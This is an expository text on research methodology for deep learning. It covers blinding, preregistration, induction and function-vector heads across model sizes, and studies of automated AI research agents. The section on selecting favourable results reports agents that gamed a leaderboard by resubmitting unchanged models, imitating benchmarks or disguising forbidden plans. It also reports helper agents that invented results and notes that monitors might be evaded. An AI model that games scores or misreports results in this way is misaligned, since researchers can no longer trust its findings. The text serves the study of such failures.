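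Blind analysis, common in particle physics, hides the answer until the researcher has fixed the method. In deep learning, a colleague could randomly rename the conditions "A" and "B" and reveal which is which only after the researcher has settled the exclusions, metrics and plots. People could also name a network's features without knowing whether each came from a trained network or a random one. Hofman and colleagues used a form of blinding by giving the students data with shuffled outcomes. The students could check for missing values and see how the answers were distributed, but could not search for the variables that predicted depression.

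Forde and Paganini borrow a different habit from particle physics. They write the performance of a modified network as

baseline + μ × expected improvement

where μ is 1 if the modification works as predicted and 0 if it does nothing. The optimiser, the starting parameters and the dataset also shift performance, and the researcher should estimate their influence in experiments separate from those that measure μ. Suppose that these factors shift accuracy by a standard deviation of one point, and that the expected improvement is half a point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so one comparison can hardly distinguish μ = 1 from μ = 0. They think it plausible that many published improvements come from experiments too insensitive to detect them.

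### Where preregistration matters less

Jamie Simon thinks preregistration matters less when there are few hypotheses and plenty of evidence. Medicine and psychology adopted it partly because a new trial can take years, so researchers may have to find and test an effect in the same dataset. A researcher studying small networks can train another one the same day. If the hypothesis came from a chance pattern, that pattern probably won't appear in the next run.

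Repeated testing can replace a registered plan when a researcher considers few hypotheses, as long as she reports the tests that failed. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. It will pass three independent tests about once in 8,000 attempts. If she considers ten false hypotheses, the chance that any of them passes all three tests is about 0.1%, but if she considers 2.1 million, about 260 will pass.

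Research on the edge of stability fits Simon's description well. The theory specifies the plateau in advance, so researchers have little room to choose a convenient threshold afterwards. The random-label experiment and much of the work on modular addition also fit it, because new seeds and moduli are easy to try.

The argument is weaker for interpretability in large language models. Researchers often have only one network to study, with thousands of heads and perhaps millions of features, and they can define a feature or a circuit in many ways. Studies of emergent misalignment fall in between. Fine-tuning another copy takes fairly little compute, but the results depend on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, so there are still many ways to get a preferred answer.

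Small experiments can also make Simon's condition harder to meet, because a person who can run a thousand small networks in a day can also try a thousand hypotheses. The effect depends on whether she uses the extra runs to try new ideas or to try to refute the ones she has. For small experiments, keeping a log of every run and repeating the final result on new seeds is usually enough. A large run that nobody is likely to repeat needs a written plan, because the researcher can't easily collect new evidence after seeing the results.

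## Do results carry over to large models, and can the loop be automated?

Researchers worked out most of the mechanisms described so far in small networks, which take little compute to train and are simple enough to analyse in detail. The sixth step in *Marius' alignment agenda* is to generalise, and people usually want to make the bolder claim that a large model works the same way.

### Why a mechanism may not carry over

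A large model may lack the small network's mechanism because its extra layers let it learn a better one. It may have an altered version, such as one that matches similar words where the small network matched only identical ones. It may also have several copies of the mechanism, so that removing one changes nothing, as with the two animal units in the toy classifier.

Components also interact more in larger models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces attention heads back to the training examples that promote them. It compares changes in how strongly heads continue repeated patterns in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened considerably while others grew stronger, which looks like compensation. Someone who tracked only one head in the larger model could easily misjudge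 how the overall ability had changed.

Finding a similar-looking component in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism carries over. A convincing study would measure the same behaviour in the same way at several sizes and use one fixed procedure to find the component at each size. It would then show that removing the component impairs the behaviour more than removing random components or similar ones. Some regularities of training carry over well, such as the hyperparameter settings that Simon and colleagues discuss, but they aren't evidence of which components a model uses.

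### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. After the words "red fox saw red", it raises the probability that the next word is "fox". This takes two heads in different layers. The first attends from each token to the one before it and stores a record of that previous token at the current position. The second, the induction head itself, attends to a token whose record matches the current token. At the second "red", it attends to "fox", which has the record "preceded by *red*".

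| Position | Token | Record added by the first head | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | None | No |
| 2 | fox | Preceded by *red* | Yes |
| 3 | saw | Preceded by *fox* | No |
| 4 | red | Preceded by *saw* | No |

The second head attends to position 2 and copies "fox" to the output. It needs the records from the first head, so an ordinary transformer with one layer cannot do this. The rule works for any tokens, which lets researchers test for it with meaningless text. They write a random sequence of *n* tokens twice in a row and calculate the head's prefix-matching score,

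PS = (1/*n*) Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), for *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*

where *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight that token *i* puts on token *j*. If *n* is 50, token 51 repeats token 1, so an induction head should attend from token 51 to token 2. A head that always does this perfectly scores 1.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its parameters. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They linked this broad ability to a simple copying rule because a head might also match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would let it complete more abstract patterns.

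"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between tokens near the start of a text and tokens late in it rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. This happened early in training, just as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

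Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the attention heads so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which is what the first head normally provides. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

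The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, and for some large models they could compare only about 15 points in training. They pointed out that the abrupt change might be when a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would enable other mechanisms as well as induction heads. They called their evidence for the broad hypothesis preliminary and indirect.

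### A rival set of heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that carry a compact representation of the task in a prompt. Suppose a prompt lists words with their opposites, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", and ends with "fast:". A researcher records a head's average output over many prompts like this. She then shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, puts the head's average output back in, and calculates

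FV score = P(correct answer with the output replaced) − P(correct answer without it)

A head with a high score supplies information about the task that the shuffled examples don't. In GPT-J, several heads with a relatively large effect attended to the example answers, as induction heads might, but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They selected the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, the top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. A researcher who removed many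 heads with high induction scores would therefore also remove some that carry function vectors, and could wrongly attribute their effect to induction.

To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the 2% of heads that ranked highest as function-vector heads, then did the opposite. They measured few-shot accuracy, the model's accuracy on a task after it sees a few examples in the prompt (here ten), across 19 tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially. This difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads.

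The choice of metric explains much of the apparent conflict with the earlier work. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The 2022 hypothesis was about the difference in loss, and it holds up better for that measure than for few-shot learning, which is a different ability.

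The control also limits what the experiment can show, because leaving the top function-vector heads in place keeps any head that does both jobs. The result shows that large models can work without heads that mainly do induction, but matching repeated tokens may still be a useful part of what the other heads do.

Removing heads from a finished model also can't show whether the model needed them during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, while Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, suppressing induction heads early in training should delay the function-vector heads or prevent them from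 forming. Yin and Steinhardt leave this experiment for future work.

### Size is not the only difference

A mechanism's importance can change even when model size stays roughly the same. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from the middle of the network. The third has 28 separate layers and runs eight of them twice.

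Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance and raised the loss on late tokens, and both effects were larger in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. This shows that the importance of induction heads depends on how a model gets its depth. Function-vector heads remained important, however, so the result doesn't restore the claim that induction explains most in-context learning.

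In the grown model, Kapl and colleagues traced the strongest induction heads back through training. Most descended from heads that were already strong induction heads when the network was shallow, and duplicating the layers had spread them through the model. Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion about large models may therefore apply mainly to models that have all their layers from the start. A claim that a result carries over to large models should specify how the models were trained as well as their size.

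### Agents with an open question

The goal of Hobbhahn's last step is for one person with automated tools to understand an important component in less than 24 hours. He thought this would take practice as well as tools, and he wanted the tools to be narrow and harmless. Researchers have since begun to test much broader tools, AI agents that read papers, write code and run experiments with little supervision.

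Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet published. One question was how personas in language models are structured and how controllable they are. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

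The agents handled all the engineering. They fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The reviewers liked the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents were weakest at testing and refining. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data.

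A short calculation shows why one weak test is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and the test detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a negative result, the probability that the idea is right is

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

The idea is only slightly less likely to be true than before, so the sensible next step is a larger test. The agents could have run one, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

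The agents did some parts of the loop well. The personas agent compared its method with a rival under the same training budget and abandoned its main claim when the rival did better. It also repeated an earlier negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family, a kind of replication that people often skip. In a minor result relevant to emergent misalignment, it found that fine-tuning on only the style of misaligned answers did not produce broad misalignment.

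Automated reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how good the agents' reviewer was, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. But a second run on the table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. The team did not test Fable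 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to try newer models.

### Agents with a score to raise

Agents do much better when someone else has already defined success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared their results.

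Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. This average is zero if any of the fractions is zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 27%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

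For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise, so the choice of measurements was important to the result.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison of research ability. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

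The two studies tested different parts of Hobbhahn's loop.

| Step | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a phenomenon | People supplied the question | People supplied the behaviour and its benchmarks |
| Map its conditions | Agents ran experiments, mostly on narrow data | Little mapping required |
| Find the mechanism | Relevant to both questions, with little progress | Not required |
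| Form a hypothesis | Agents proposed reasonable ones | Agents proposed training methods |
| Test and refine | Agents gave up on ideas too early | Agents improved their scores over many rounds |
| Generalise | One agent repeated a negative finding on other models | The researchers tested new benchmarks and larger models |

Chen and colleagues show that automation can speed up a search when a computer can score each attempt. Their agents were not trying to explain why models deceive or flatter people, and a training method can work without anyone knowing why it works. The study is therefore better evidence that fixing a known problem can be automated than that Hobbhahn's loop can be.

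### Do agents select favourable results?

An agent that runs hundreds of experiments has many chances to report a result that was only luck. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a kind of automated preregistration. Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method without results, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not change the explanation later. One monitor checked that the code did not use forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the description.

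Chen and colleagues then searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Repeating the attempt inflates the score just as choosing the best checkpoint does. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one case of cheating, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

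Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Seven of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to pick out favourable results, but the agents tended to give up attractive claims for negative ones. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time. However, David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought its results clearly came from choices about data made after the fact.

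We can't tell from these two studies how often agents select results in general. Chen and colleagues' agents were trying to climb a leaderboard, which directly rewards a lucky score, while the other agents had to satisfy reviewers. The 2.4% also excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents may produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The risk is greatest for tasks whose answers are hard for people to judge. Explaining a mechanism can be such a task, as the long dispute over modular addition shows. Agents are therefore most useful when a claim already has an agreed test, which they can repeat on new seeds, model sizes and model families.

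### Hobbhahn's four tests

Hobbhahn's first test of understanding was whether a researcher can predict before training that a network will learn some property. Induction heads provide one of the best recent examples. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training updates before the heads begin to form is approximately

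*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

where *B* is the number of texts in a batch and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates to about 2,170 but raises the number of tokens to 71 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, so in this case a small model is a good guide to a large one.

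The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to these same runs. The number of tokens is also the number of updates multiplied by *B* and *C*, so even a crude rule that assumed a fixed number of updates would produce a strong correlation. Repeating six of the settings with two more seeds gave similar results, which is better evidence. A stricter test would fix the equation and report its percentage error on settings not used to fit it.

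Hobbhahn asked whether a property will appear, as well as when. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form when texts were 16 tokens long or shorter. In further experiments, they could largely separate the cases where the heads formed from those where they didn't by how often pairs of tokens repeated in the data and how reliably the first token predicted the second. This comes close to passing the first test for one simple mechanism. Zhao and colleagues trained addition networks and found that, at many sizes, the random seed alone decided whether training succeeded, so the best possible prediction for those networks would be a probability.

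The second test was whether examining a network's circuits can show that it has learned an ability before anyone runs a benchmark. The prefix-matching score does this to some extent. Aoyama and colleagues found that it rose shortly before models became accurate at completing repeated sequences. But the correct token's rank among the model's guesses improved at about the same time as the score, so much of the early warning arises because accuracy counts only the top guess.

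Function-vector scores are less useful for this purpose. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear relation between these scores and model size, although the heads' effect on few-shot accuracy grew with size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had low scores, but removing its function-vector heads still did more harm than removing its induction heads. A low score therefore does not reliably show that a model lacks the ability. Researchers can pass the second test only for a few behaviours whose circuits they already understand well. Hobbhahn's own example, two-digit addition in a language model, is harder than continuing a repeated sequence.

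The third test was to use very few prompts, such as ten, to find the part of a network responsible for a task. Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts for each of 26 tasks to find function-vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, replacing one head at a time on every prompt takes about 2.7 million runs. Induction heads take far fewer runs to find, because one run on a repeated random sequence shows the attention pattern of every head. Ten such sequences would probably be enough to list the candidates, but only because researchers already know which pattern to look for. They would still need an ablation to show that the candidates matter.

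The fourth test was to explain a particular behaviour within a time limit, for example by finding the "car circuit" of a language model in 60 minutes. Neither study of agents attempted this. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had six days and did not produce an answer the reviewers accepted, while Chen and colleagues' agents needed about six hours to beat human ideas on a task that is easier to score. A fair trial could use networks with hand-built circuits, like those Shi and colleagues used as controls, so that the examiners know the right answer. The person or agent would have an hour to explain the circuit and predict the effects of several new interventions, and the examiners would score those predictions.
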